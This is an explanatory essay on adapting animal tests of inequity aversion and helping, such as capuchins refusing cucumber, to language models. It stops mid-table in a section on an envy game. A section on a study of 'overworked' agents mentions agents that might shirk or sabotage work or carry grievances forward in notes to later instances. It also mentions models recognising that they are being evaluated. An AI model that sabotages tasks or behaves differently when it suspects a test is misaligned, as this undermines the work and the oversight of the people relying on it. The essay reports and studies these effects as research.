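# Animal tests of fairness and helping, applied to AI agents

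## Why tests made for animals are tried on AI

Comparative cognition is the study of how different species perceive, learn and decide, mostly through controlled behavioural experiments. Researchers in the field study animals such as apes, crows, bees and cuttlefish. Some study memory, for example by testing whether a scrub jay knows how long ago it buried a worm. Others study social behaviour, including fairness, sharing, helping and punishment, and have designed experiments that don't require the subject to speak. Researchers have recently begun running versions of these experiments, along with related games from economics, on artificial intelligence, mostly on the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

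Animal researchers rely on behaviour because animals can't explain what they do. But observation alone reveals little about the cause of a behaviour, since different processes can produce the same one. *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of crows that drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. The crows may have learned that cars crack nuts, or they may drop nuts from a height because crows did so long before there were cars. As a first step towards finding out which, a researcher compares what crows do when a car is coming with what they do when the road is empty, and accounts for other factors, such as the season or the distance to the nearest nut tree. Such comparisons are called controls, and designing the right ones is much of the skill in the field.

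### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

The field's standard warning is the case of Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and could also read a clock and recognise playing cards. Observers suspected a trick by his trainer, but Hans performed just as well when the trainer was away. An official German board studied him in 1904 and concluded that his abilities were genuine.

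The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the real explanation in 1907. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells his work in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her talk at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Pfungst varied who asked the questions and what the horse could see. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer and when he could not see the questioner's face. He had been using tiny changes in the questioner's expression to decide when to stop tapping. The questioners did not know they were giving these cues, and Pfungst could not stop giving them even when he tried. Sending the trainer out of the room had guarded against fraud, but not against unintentional cues from other questioners.

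The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule for such cases in 1894. Under Morgan's canon, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it as well. In Hans's case, they should prefer face-reading to arithmetic as the explanation.

Many animal researchers follow the canon, but many philosophers reject it. One objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody has settled what "higher" means. Another is that simplicity can favour either kind of explanation. In the debate over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to others), Michael Tomasello and Josep Call noted that this single hypothesis explains the existing results, while the supposedly simpler account needs a new behavioural rule for each experiment. The reasoning can also become circular. Irina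 Mikhalevich pointed out that if researchers choose associative learning (linking events that occur together) whenever it fits the data, it will seem more widespread than it is, which will seem to justify choosing it again.

Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich defend a different reading of Morgan. They argue that he thought higher faculties evolve from lower ones and should therefore be rarer in nature, which is a reason to favour explanations that use lower faculties. That argument does not carry over to AI. A language model has no place on the tree of life, and the ranking of faculties from lower to higher fits it poorly. Reciting a published paper on fairness would be astonishing in a monkey, but it is one of the easiest things for a language model to do. Only the canon's practice of listing rival explanations and then testing them still applies.

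### The tests

In an unequal-reward test, two subjects do the same work but one gets a better reward, and the experimenter watches whether the other keeps working. The best-known subjects are capuchin monkeys that refuse cucumber while a neighbour gets grapes. Tests of dividing a reward come from economics. In the dictator game, one player splits a sum and the other has no say, while in the ultimatum game the other player can refuse the split, leaving both with nothing. In a token exchange task, the subject hands over a token to receive a reward. In a prosocial choice test, it chooses between rewarding only itself and also rewarding a partner, without giving up anything extra. A helping test records whether the subject helps someone nearby who is struggling with a task. In a third-party punishment test, a bystander whom nobody has harmed can give up some of its own resources to penalise someone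 who treated another unfairly.

Prosocial behaviour here means behaviour that benefits another, whatever the motive. Altruism is narrower: it means giving something up to benefit another. A subject that feeds its partner in a prosocial choice test has acted prosocially, but the choice is not evidence of altruism because the subject gave nothing up.

### What kind of subject a language model is

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. Developers usually add post-training, which shapes the model's conduct, for instance towards helpfulness. An AI agent is a system that takes actions over several steps. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, calls tools, keeps records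 and runs the loop of acting and observing. In some experiments, the "agent" is just a language model that reads a description of a game and its own role, then answers with a choice.

A finding about a language model alone may not hold for an agent built on it, and vice versa. Van Duijn and colleagues mention language models that could not coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

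AI systems differ from monkeys in ways that affect what these tests can show. A language model has probably read about the experiments that researchers run on it, so when it answers fairly, it may be repeating what it read. A monkey's refusal of food is informative because the monkey gives up something it wants. A language model has no hunger, and the "grape" it receives is only a word or a number in a running score. Van Duijn and colleagues note that even an agent that runs code and deletes files has no physical stakes, because it cannot die or hurt itself in any meaningful sense, at least for now.

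AI models can also be copied. An experimenter can start the same model a thousand times from the same state and change a single word between runs, which no animal laboratory can do. But those runs are more like one animal taking the test a thousand times, and forgetting it each time, than like a thousand different animals. And when two copies of a model play against each other, each is in some sense playing against itself, which makes the game an odd test of generosity.

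A final reason for using animal tests is that what artificial agents say about themselves is weak evidence. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that, unlike animals, they can explain, persuade, apologise and simulate empathy. Their training history, safety tuning, tools and standing instructions may also all change the psychological profile they appear to have. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing–doing gap", in which what models state in text sometimes fits badly with what they do as agents. Tests that record choices instead of opinions avoid only part of this problem, because a choice in a game that exists as a written description is itself text.

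### The case for borrowing the methods

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025), the cognitive scientists Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz argue that debates about AI minds closely resemble the early debates about animal minds, and that AI researchers should learn from the tools developed out of those earlier debates. They worry about both overestimating and underestimating AI minds.

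A bad test can hide an ability. Dogs once seemed to lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects, because they failed a task in which a container carried a reward out of sight. They failed because they followed the container, and several other tasks now suggest that they do have the ability. Voudouris and his co-authors see a similar problem in the difficulty language models have had with adding large numbers. A model reads text in chunks, and the usual chunking splits long numbers in awkward places. When researchers made the model split numbers from right to left, its arithmetic improved greatly.

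A subject can also pass a bad test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Some image-recognition networks matched or beat people at naming objects in photographs, but failed when the photographs were changed in ways too small for a person to notice. The networks had relied mostly on surface features such as texture, much as Hans had relied on faces.

Researchers were adapting animal experiments for AI well before this argument appeared. The 2019 Animal-AI Testbed offered 300 tasks based on such experiments, in categories such as tool use and delayed gratification. In a later comparison, AI systems did about as well as children aged six to ten on basic navigation and worse on harder tasks such as detours, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models tasks modelled on published rodent experiments, with a numerical reward as the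 only feedback. Unlike these tasks, a fairness test has no right answer, so it is harder to say what counts as passing.

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) turned the lessons of animal research into five principles in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They ask researchers to design adversarial controls, which try to disprove the researchers' own explanation. In a 1967 study, for example, chimpanzees chose the picture that matched a sample in more than 90 per cent of trials, and seemed to have understood matching. Further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose when.

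Another principle is to vary the materials. Macaques that seem to count dots might instead be judging the total inked area or the size of each dot, so Brannon and Terrace (2000) used seven sets of pictures to keep the animals from succeeding without counting. The equivalent for a fairness game is reframing, which means changing a task's story or wording while keeping its payoffs the same.

The remaining principles are to study how a subject fails and not just whether it does, to keep behaviour apart from mechanism, and to "meet the organism where it is". Animal researchers keep behaviour and mechanism apart when they describe how adult meerkats give young pups injured prey to practise on. They call this "functional" teaching because they do not know whether the adults have any idea of what the pups know. Meeting the organism where it is means setting only tasks that the subject can engage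 with, because failing any other task is not evidence that it lacks intelligence.

*Position* also tries out the principles on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The test was of transitive inference, such as working out that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. Given a list of animals in their true order of size, the model answered 97 per cent of the questions correctly. When the order was reversed, so that the list contradicted the facts, it answered 78 per cent correctly. The experimenters then removed all mention of size. They showed the model pairs of words from a hidden order of seven, with "correct" and "incorrect" as feedback. The model needed only three to five trials to learn which word won in each neighbouring pair, but on new pairs it scored 40 per cent, roughly what guessing would give.

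GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures don't show what current models can do. They do show how much the conclusion depends on when the experimenter stops testing. Someone who had used only the true list would have reported near-perfect reasoning. The poor score on the word pairs is also inconclusive, since a model might be able to reason transitively but not recognise that this odd guessing game calls for it.

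Some people think language models are too unlike any living thing for a comparison with animals to be useful, because the models consume so much data and computing power and depend so heavily on language. Rane and colleagues answer that researchers in animal cognition have always studied extremely diverse forms of intelligence and have found practices that work across them (researchers have tested transitive inference in both rats and wasps). Rane and colleagues admit that the results may be less interesting than they hope.

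Their answer is convincing for the methods and less so for the tests. Behaviour in any system can have more than one cause, so controls are useful everywhere. But each test depends on assumptions about its subject. The unequal-reward test works only if the subject wants the better food and notices who else is getting it. If either assumption is false of a language model, a faithful copy of the monkey procedure may measure something else. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures.

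### Three claims about fairness, and a formula

If an AI agent has ten dollars to divide and offers five, one could claim that it behaves fairly, at least in this game. A record of its choices is enough evidence for that claim. A stronger claim is that a fairness-like mechanism produces the behaviour, meaning that something in the system tracks who gets how much and this guides the choice. The offer might instead come from a habit of picking the middle number, or from remembered accounts of what people do. An even stronger claim is that the agent values fairness, meaning that it has a stable disposition to favour fair outcomes across situations, including when doing so leaves it worse off. An agent might have the mechanism but not the value, for example if the mechanism operated only when the prompt contained the word "fair".

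AI researchers have an advantage over people who study monkeys when investigating mechanism, because they can examine a model's internal activity directly. They can train a small classifier to read a piece of information from that activity, and if it succeeds, this suggests that the information is there. They can then alter the activity, and if the model's answer changes, this suggests that the model uses the information. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work of this kind on two fairly small models. Researchers separated what a character in a story believed from what was true, and changed the models' performance by adjusting the activity that encoded this information. For agents in the middle of an interaction, the same textbook lists almost no evidence beyond behaviour for any of the capacities it covers.

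For behaviour itself, economists have a measure. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes. With two players it reads:

U = own payoff − alpha × max(other − own, 0) − beta × max(own − other, 0)

U stands for utility, or how good the outcome is for the player in the player's own judgment. max(x, 0) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies at a time. Alpha sets the penalty for having less than the other player (disadvantageous inequity), and beta sets the penalty for having more (advantageous inequity). Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is never larger than alpha, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume that beta is at least 0 and less than 1, since a player with a beta of 1 would be willing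 to throw away a dollar just to reduce a lead.

In an ultimatum game over ten dollars, suppose the proposer offers two and keeps eight. For a responder with an alpha of 0.5, accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder refuses. A purely selfish responder, whose alpha is zero, takes the two dollars. People often refuse low offers, and most proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum.

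A researcher can fit alpha and beta to the choices of a student or a language model, but the fitted numbers describe those choices without explaining what produces them. The formula has no explicit term for the other player's intentions or for inequality between two other people, which a bystander who punishes seems to care about. It also doesn't account for some refusals of a poor reward. A responder who refuses in the ultimatum game also takes away the proposer's eight dollars. But when the partner keeps the better reward regardless, a subject that refuses loses its own reward and widens the gap, so the formula predicts that the subject will accept, however large its alpha.

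## Capuchin monkeys that refuse cucumber

Capuchins, small and sociable monkeys from South America, sometimes refuse in this situation. The primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported this in *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), a study famous partly for its video of a capuchin throwing cucumber back at the experimenter. They concluded that aversion to inequity probably evolved long before humans did. Researchers have argued about this ever since, mainly over whether the monkeys mind what their neighbour gets or only what they get themselves.

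### The experiment

Two capuchins sat side by side, separated by mesh, so that each could see the other's rewards. The experimenter gave one of them a token, a small granite rock, and held out an open hand. If the monkey put the rock in it within 60 seconds, the experimenter gave the monkey a piece of food from a transparent bowl. Then the other monkey had a turn. The monkeys had at least two years' practice at these exchanges and almost always completed them.

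The poorer reward was a quarter of a slice of cucumber and the better one was a grape. Every capuchin chose the grape over the cucumber at least nine times in ten, but they all readily worked for cucumber when nothing better was available.

The subject worked for cucumber in every condition, and only what happened on the partner's side changed. *Yerkes study*, a university news report (Duncan, 2003), gives the share of exchanges that subjects completed in each condition.

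| Condition | On the partner's side | Exchanges completed by the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Partner exchanges a token for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequality | Partner exchanges a token for a grape | 60% |
| Effort control | Partner gets a grape without doing anything | 20% |
| Food control | No partner; the experimenter puts a grape where the partner usually sits | 55% |

Each monkey went through every condition twice, on different days, with 25 exchanges each time. In a little under half of the failed exchanges, the monkey didn't hand back the token, and in the rest it didn't accept or eat the food. Monkeys often threw the token or the food out of the chamber.

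These figures come from five female monkeys. Brosnan and de Waal also started with five males, but in preliminary tests the males exchanged just as willingly when a partner got grapes, and only the females went on to the full experiment.

### Grapes in an empty cage

In 2004 the psychologist Clive Wynne pointed to the last row of the table. Fletcher (2008), in *Attending to the Outcome of Others*, gives his figures, which differ slightly from Duncan's. The monkeys refused 43 per cent of the time when a partner got the grape and 49 per cent when the grape went to an empty place. In the second case no other monkey was getting anything better, so there was no inequity to object to. Seeing grapes seemed to be enough to put the monkeys off cucumber.

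Brosnan and de Waal replied that refusals changed differently over time in the two conditions, which the averages did not show. Over the 25 exchanges, refusals rose when a partner was getting grapes and fell when the grapes were only visible. Their original test could not have shown this convincingly, because with five animals the lowest p-value it could produce was 0.06. When they compared the slopes of the trends instead, the difference was clear (p < 0.001). But the data came from the same five monkeys, so the new analysis provides little evidence about whether other capuchins would do the same.

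A rising trend also has more than one possible explanation. A neighbour eating grape after grape may keep a monkey's attention on grapes in a way that untouched fruit does not. On the other hand, the food control may have produced more refusals than it should have. The experimenter left the grapes in the empty cage, and with no partner to eat them, they piled up in front of the subject. A later experiment by Dubreuil and colleagues found that capuchins refused most when good food was visible and accumulating.

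### Disappointed by the food or by the person

Wynne's objection grew into the disappointment hypothesis, which is that the subject refuses a poor reward because it has seen a better one, whoever received it. The hypothesis has two main forms, neither of which involves the other monkey. In the food form, seeing the grape makes the monkey expect one, or makes cucumber less appealing by comparison. In the social form, the monkey is disappointed in the experimenter, who has grapes and could hand one over.

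A related explanation, usually called frustration, is that an animal refuses cucumber because it has recently eaten grapes itself. This was possible in the 2003 study because the monkeys served as both subjects and partners. When Roma and colleagues prevented monkeys from switching roles, refusal rates were low. But van Wolkenten and colleagues later found that a capuchin's refusals did not depend on what it had received in the previous exchange.

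Researchers use three controls to distinguish inequity aversion from disappointment. In the first, which Brosnan and de Waal ran themselves, the good food goes to an empty cage. In the second, the experimenter holds up a grape and then gives both animals cucumber. Inequity aversion predicts few refusals in both cases, since no other animal is doing better, while disappointment predicts many. In the third, a machine replaces the experimenter and gives out the same unequal rewards. An animal that refused because it was disappointed in a person should then stop refusing, while one that objects to its partner's better reward should continue.

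In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) combined the first and third controls in a study of nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. After a chimpanzee took a tool from an apparatus, either a person or a machine dropped the better food into a trap and put the poorer food where the chimpanzee could get it by pushing the tool back in. The better food always went to the other side, where a partner was sometimes present to eat it.

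The chimpanzees refused food in 26.1 per cent of trials when a person distributed it and in 2.4 per cent when the machine did. When the person distributed it, they refused more often without a partner, the opposite of what inequity aversion predicts. The results also counted against the food form of the disappointment hypothesis, because the better food was visible in every condition. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that watching another chimpanzee eat may make food harder to turn down.

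In *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*, Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in 12 monkeys that pulled a lever for food. When a person handed out the food, the median refusal rate was 16.7 per cent beside a partner that got better food and 25 per cent alone. With a machine, the rates were zero and 4.2 per cent. In another condition, the partner also got the poorer food, and the monkeys hardly ever refused, even when a person served it. If disappointment in the person were the only cause, they should have refused there too, since better food was still on display. But the person never reached for the better food in that condition, so the monkeys may not have thought it was available.

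Bonobos behaved differently. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) reports that six bonobos, in a token exchange task where both foods were always visible, refused more often when the partner got the better food. In a second experiment, modelled on the chimpanzee study, they refused most when a machine distributed the food and a partner benefited. Disappointment in a human distributor cannot explain that. But when a person distributed the food, the partner's presence did not raise refusals in the same way, which fits neither inequity aversion nor the bonobos' behaviour in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this, and cautiously take the results as support for inequity aversion.

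In all three experiments, one small group dealt with a person and another with a machine, so a few individuals that refused often could have produced much of the difference between the groups. Among the macaques served by a person, for example, the three males refused at a median rate of 41.7 per cent and the four females at 8.3 per cent.

### Combining the studies

Pooling data from several studies is one way to get around small samples. For *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), Ritov, Völter and colleagues asked for the raw data from 30 studies in which an animal could accept or reject a reward while a partner got something better. They received and used data from 23, covering 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species, including capuchins, chimpanzees, gorillas, crows and parrots. Twenty of the studies used token exchange.

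They fitted three statistical models, each estimating how much a feature of the situation changes the odds that an animal refuses. The models allow the effect to differ between species, studies and individual animals. A coefficient of zero means no effect, and a positive one means more refusals. The table's last column converts each coefficient into the number by which the feature multiplies the odds of refusal.

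| Model | Comparison | Coefficient (95% interval) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 1.29 (0.97 to 1.72) |
| 2 | Better reward presented, against no better reward presented | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 1.67 (1.11 to 2.60) |
| 3 | Partner treated better, against better reward merely presented | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 1.00 (0.68 to 1.41) |

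Model 1 tests whether animals refuse more when a partner is better off. The estimate is in that direction, but the interval includes zero. Model 2 tests whether animals refuse more when they are disappointed because they can see a better reward, and finds a clear effect. However, when a partner gets a grape, the animal also sees a grape, so the trials that count as unequal in Model 1 count as disappointing in Model 2. Model 3 separates the two explanations by including only trials with a better reward in view, from the 17 studies that had the right controls. Whether the partner got the better reward made essentially no difference on average. Ritov and colleagues registered the first model before collecting the data and added the other two afterwards.

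This is the best evidence against the inequity reading, but it is weaker for some species than the title suggests. The interval for Model 3 includes a 41 per cent increase in the odds of refusal. For capuchins alone, Model 3 had just 30 animals from three studies, and its coefficient was 0.332 with an interval from −0.156 to 0.830. At the upper end, a partner's better treatment would more than double the odds. The disappointment effect was also not statistically significant in capuchins or chimpanzees taken separately. The pooled data are evidence against a large, general aversion to inequity across these species, but they leave the question fairly open for capuchins.

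Ritov and colleagues counted a trial as disappointing if a person handled the better food or a partner ate it. In Engelmann's experiment, a machine sometimes delivered the better food to an empty cage where the chimpanzee could see it, and refusals were rare. Ritov and colleagues counted those trials as free of disappointment, although the food form of disappointment predicts disappointment there. Only two of the 23 studies compared people with machines, so they could not distinguish the two forms.

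Ritov and colleagues could not get data from seven studies, but only one of those had reported inequity aversion. Leaving out dog experiments is a larger gap, because many of them have reported it. Ritov and colleagues excluded them because they usually count how many times a dog obeys a command before it gives up, which does not fit a model of single yes-or-no choices. Disappointment in the experimenter does not obviously explain the dog results. According to Engelmann and colleagues, an earlier study that compared a person with a machine did not find dogs more likely to refuse with the person present.

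The meta-analysis also excluded tasks in which animals cooperate or choose between two divisions of food. It did not test whether inequity aversion appears only under certain conditions, though researchers have proposed many, including the animals' sex, age, hunger and how long they have lived together. Ritov and colleagues reply that some of these, such as hunger, should also suppress disappointment, yet they still found disappointment.

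### The case for inequity aversion in animals

Brosnan and de Waal (2014) defended their interpretation with an evolutionary argument. An animal that often works with others needs to notice when it gets less than its partner, because this is a sign that cooperating no longer benefits it. Inequity aversion should then be strongest in species that cooperate with animals other than mates and relatives, and they argue that experiments have found this. Orangutans and squirrel monkeys, for example, don't show the capuchins' pattern of refusals. In *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, Brosnan (2023) still holds that individuals in some other species object when a partner gets a better outcome.

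The meta-analysis poses a problem for this argument. The species in which researchers have reported inequity aversion are all cooperative, yet Ritov and colleagues still found no significant effect when they analysed these species separately. Proponents of the argument would need to specify more precisely how cooperative a species must be before the effect should appear.

A second defence of the inequity aversion hypothesis is that it applies only when the animals have to work for the food. Schweinfurth and Call reviewed 17 studies of capuchins, some with more than one dataset, in *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*. None of the five datasets in which monkeys got food for free showed inequity aversion, compared with five out of ten for token exchange and four out of five for pulling a bar or drawer. If the sight of better food were the whole explanation, the monkeys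 should have refused free cucumber too. Ritov and colleagues, though, used only trials in which the subject had to work, so the effort requirement alone cannot reconcile the hypothesis with their results.

Schweinfurth and Call also found that capuchins with access to food before or after testing were more likely to show the effect than capuchins on restricted food. They suggest asking when capuchins are averse to inequity instead of whether they are. That may be right, but the median sample was only eight monkeys, and results tended to agree within a laboratory and differ between laboratories. Some other difference between laboratories might therefore explain the apparent effect of feeding.

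### Refusing makes the gap wider

Even if a monkey refuses only because of its partner, there is a problem with calling this inequity aversion in the economists' sense. Suppose cucumber is worth 1 to the monkey and a grape is worth 3. The partner keeps its grape whatever the subject does. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, which subtracts a penalty of alpha for each unit by which the other player is ahead, the subject's two options are worth:

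- Accept: 1 − alpha × (3 − 1) = 1 − 2·alpha
- Refuse: 0 − alpha × (3 − 0) = −3·alpha

Refusing the cucumber widens the gap from 2 to 3, so accepting is better by 1 + alpha. The more a monkey disliked being behind, the stronger its reason to accept would be. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the same point without the algebra in *Inequity Aversion in Capuchins?* (2004).

In their 2004 reply, Brosnan and de Waal accepted that the monkeys could not change the division of rewards. They said they had mainly wanted to know whether capuchins would recognise inequality and react to it. They regard this as a step towards the human response, and a willingness to give something up to change another's reward as a further step. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it gives up part of the original claim, because they define inequity aversion as a willingness to sacrifice to make outcomes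 more equal, and the monkeys' refusals did not make outcomes more equal.

People may sometimes refuse in the same way. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, a review, compares the capuchins with human players in the impunity game, a variant of the ultimatum game in which a player who refuses an offer loses money but the other player does not. A person who turns down money in this game might be expressing anger or protecting their pride, but cannot be trying to equalise payoffs.

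Refusal may also be a protest meant to change the experimenter's behaviour. The calculation above treats each exchange as if it were the last, but the monkeys had 25 in a row. Suppose 20 remain after this one. By refusing, the monkey gives up one piece of cucumber, worth 1. If the experimenter responded by switching to grapes, the monkey would gain 2 on each remaining exchange, or 40 in total. Refusing would then be worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-40 chance of success. This calculation doesn't include alpha, so protest makes sense even for a monkey that does not care what its partner gets.

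Engelmann and colleagues doubted that this explanation fully accounted for their chimpanzees' behaviour. An animal trying to influence the experimenter should make its objection obvious, but their chimpanzees threw the tool out of the room in less than 2 per cent of trials and almost never begged. Mostly they kept the tool and moved away, or dropped it on the floor. The argument is fair for those chimpanzees but less persuasive for the 2003 capuchins, which often threw things.

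### Choice tasks and children

A better test would let the subject reduce the inequality. Fletcher gave seven male capuchins a choice between two drawers. Both gave the subject one piece of food, but one drawer gave the partner one piece and the other gave it three. Under the formula, the equal drawer is worth 1 and the unequal drawer 1 − 2·alpha, so a subject with any aversion to being behind should choose the equal one. The capuchins chose it more often than chance when a partner was present, but chose at random when there was no partner.

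This result is hard to explain as disappointment, because the subject got the same food either way. But the preference was weak, and only one of the seven monkeys showed a statistically significant preference on its own. The subject also gave up no food by choosing the equal drawer. That drawer kept the partner's food to a minimum, so a monkey that wanted its neighbour to get as little as possible would have made the same choice. An option that gave the partner nothing would have helped to tell the two motives apart.

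Takimoto and colleagues let capuchins choose between an equal outcome and one that favored themselves. According to Schweinfurth and Call, the monkeys preferred the equal outcome when facing a lower-ranking partner, but not when a screen hid that partner. They had no preference when facing a higher-ranking partner, but favored themselves when a screen hid that partner. These results suggest that the monkeys paid attention to who was watching or receiving. A general dislike of inequality should not depend so much on rank. In a later experiment, Takimoto and Fujita found the preference for equality only when both monkeys had helped to obtain the food.

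The test most closely modelled on a human one gave a negative result. In *Capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, show no evidence for inequity aversion*, McAuliffe, Chang and colleagues (2015) adapted experiments in which children can give up their own reward to prevent an unequal division. Six capuchins pressed one button to accept an offer of food and another to reject it. They paid attention only to their own food, whether the division favoured them or their partner, and their choices and reaction times were the same with and without a partner.

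In tasks of this kind, rejecting an offer cancels both rewards, so with the earlier numbers, rejecting is worth 0 and accepting is worth 1 − 2·alpha. A monkey should reject only if its alpha is above 0.5. The choices therefore don't rule out a mild aversion too weak to outweigh a piece of food, although the matching reaction times don't suggest one.

Children often turn down a reward when another child would get more. According to Ritov and colleagues, children as young as four have done this in every culture that researchers have studied. Aversion to getting more than others usually appears later, and not in every culture. The review *Inequity aversion in dogs* describes this second aversion as typically absent in animals, citing one possible case in chimpanzees.

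*Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) compares the two species directly. The children objected to both kinds of inequality when another person was involved, but to neither in a nonsocial version of the task. They were therefore making a social comparison, which has been hard to demonstrate in animals. The nine chimpanzees tried to get as much as they could for themselves in both versions.

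However, people sometimes refuse unequal offers even when no other person stands to gain. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an experiment by Sanfey and colleagues in which adults received unequal offers from a person or a computer. They rejected more of the person's offers, but also many of the computer's.

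## AI agents paid less than their co-workers

Researchers have told AI agents that a co-worker earned more, which puts the agents in roughly the position of the capuchin with the cucumber. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026), Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, and the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen tested whether working conditions change the political attitudes that agents express. Unequal pay, one of the conditions, made much less difference than tedious work did.

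### Worker C

Hall, Imas and Nguyen ran 3,680 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They varied four things independently.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | The manager accepts it quickly with clear feedback, or rejects adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining what is wrong |
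| Pay | Equal; unequal by performance; unequal by coin flip; more for a human-operated system |
| Manager | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

That makes 32 combinations, averaging 115 sessions each. The coin flip is the pay condition closest to the capuchin test, because nothing about the work justifies the difference in pay.

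The agents learned how many credits each worker got only after finishing the task. They then rated their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with political statements about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI. They also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

Agents whose work the manager kept rejecting expressed less faith in the system. Their answers moved by about 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. The biggest change was that they agreed more that society needs radical restructuring. Unlike the other two models, Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality and more inclined to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly.

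Hall, Imas and Nguyen think these shifts are more meaningful than they look. They cite Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. For Sonnet, d reached 0.6, usually considered a medium to large effect. But if Sonnet's answers moved by 0.3 of a point, a d of 0.6 means their standard deviation was only 0.5. Sonnet's answers would then vary so little that even a small shift produces a sizeable d. In a group of people with a standard deviation of 1.5, the same shift would give a d of 0.2, which is small.

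Being paid less because of a coin flip made no big difference to the agents' political answers, and neither did the manager's manner. This surprised the researchers, and it doesn't fit the way the story spread. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) described mistreated agents that complained about inequality and demanded collective bargaining rights. However, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words most typical of agents with tedious work.

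This is weak evidence that agents don't mind unequal pay. The rejections lasted several rounds, while the agent was told about pay only once, at the end. An agent could also object to its own pay without changing its mind about trade unions. And the credits may have meant nothing to it. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, and found that offering money in the prompt had no effect on performance.

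### Notes to a later self

A language model normally keeps nothing from a session after it ends, so any change in its answers should disappear too. But many agents now save notes on what they have learned for use in later sessions. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, Hall, Imas and Nguyen asked agents to write a short note to a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. One Gemini 3 Pro agent advised its successor to "guard your internal state against the frustration of being unheard".

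New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the work. Those with notes from agents that had done the tedious version still gave more radical answers on average, although nobody had repeatedly rejected the new agents' work. The researchers call this result preliminary because the follow-up was small.

The notes rarely mentioned politics, but almost all described the working conditions. A new agent had therefore read an account of arbitrary management shortly before it answered questions about whether the system was legitimate. A stranger's account might have had the same effect. A researcher could test this by giving new agents the same notes but attributing them to a human employee or a character in a novel.

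Hall, Imas and Nguyen accept that the agents are role-playing in a sense, and do not think they have been radicalised as a person might be. A model can adopt a persona, which is a character or role that suits its prompt or situation. An agent with thankless work may adopt the persona of someone who does such work. Its training text contains plenty of complaints about bad jobs. The researchers argue that this could still matter, because an agent that shortlists job applicants or decides insurance claims might act on its persona's attitudes. It might also shirk or sabotage its work, though the experiment measured only what agents said.

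Some of the agents' writing also showed evaluation awareness, meaning the model recognised it was probably in a test. An agent that notices it is in a study of overworked employees can guess what such employees are supposed to say. This explanation is hard to separate from role-play here, since both predict that agents will say what the situation seems to call for.

### Giving up points to hold back a peer

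Testing models' choices avoids some of these problems. In *neuralFOMO*, Pungalia, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) looked for envy with a game in which a model chooses how many points it and another model receive. They used three sets of options. Each cell below gives the model's own points first and the other model's second.

| Option | "Constant" gap | "Increasing" gap | "Decreasing" gap |
|---|---|---|---|
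| A | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| B | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| C | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| D | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |

Option A gives the model the most points, but fewer than its peer gets. Option B gives the model one point less than A does, and gives the peer five, six or eight points less, depending on the set.

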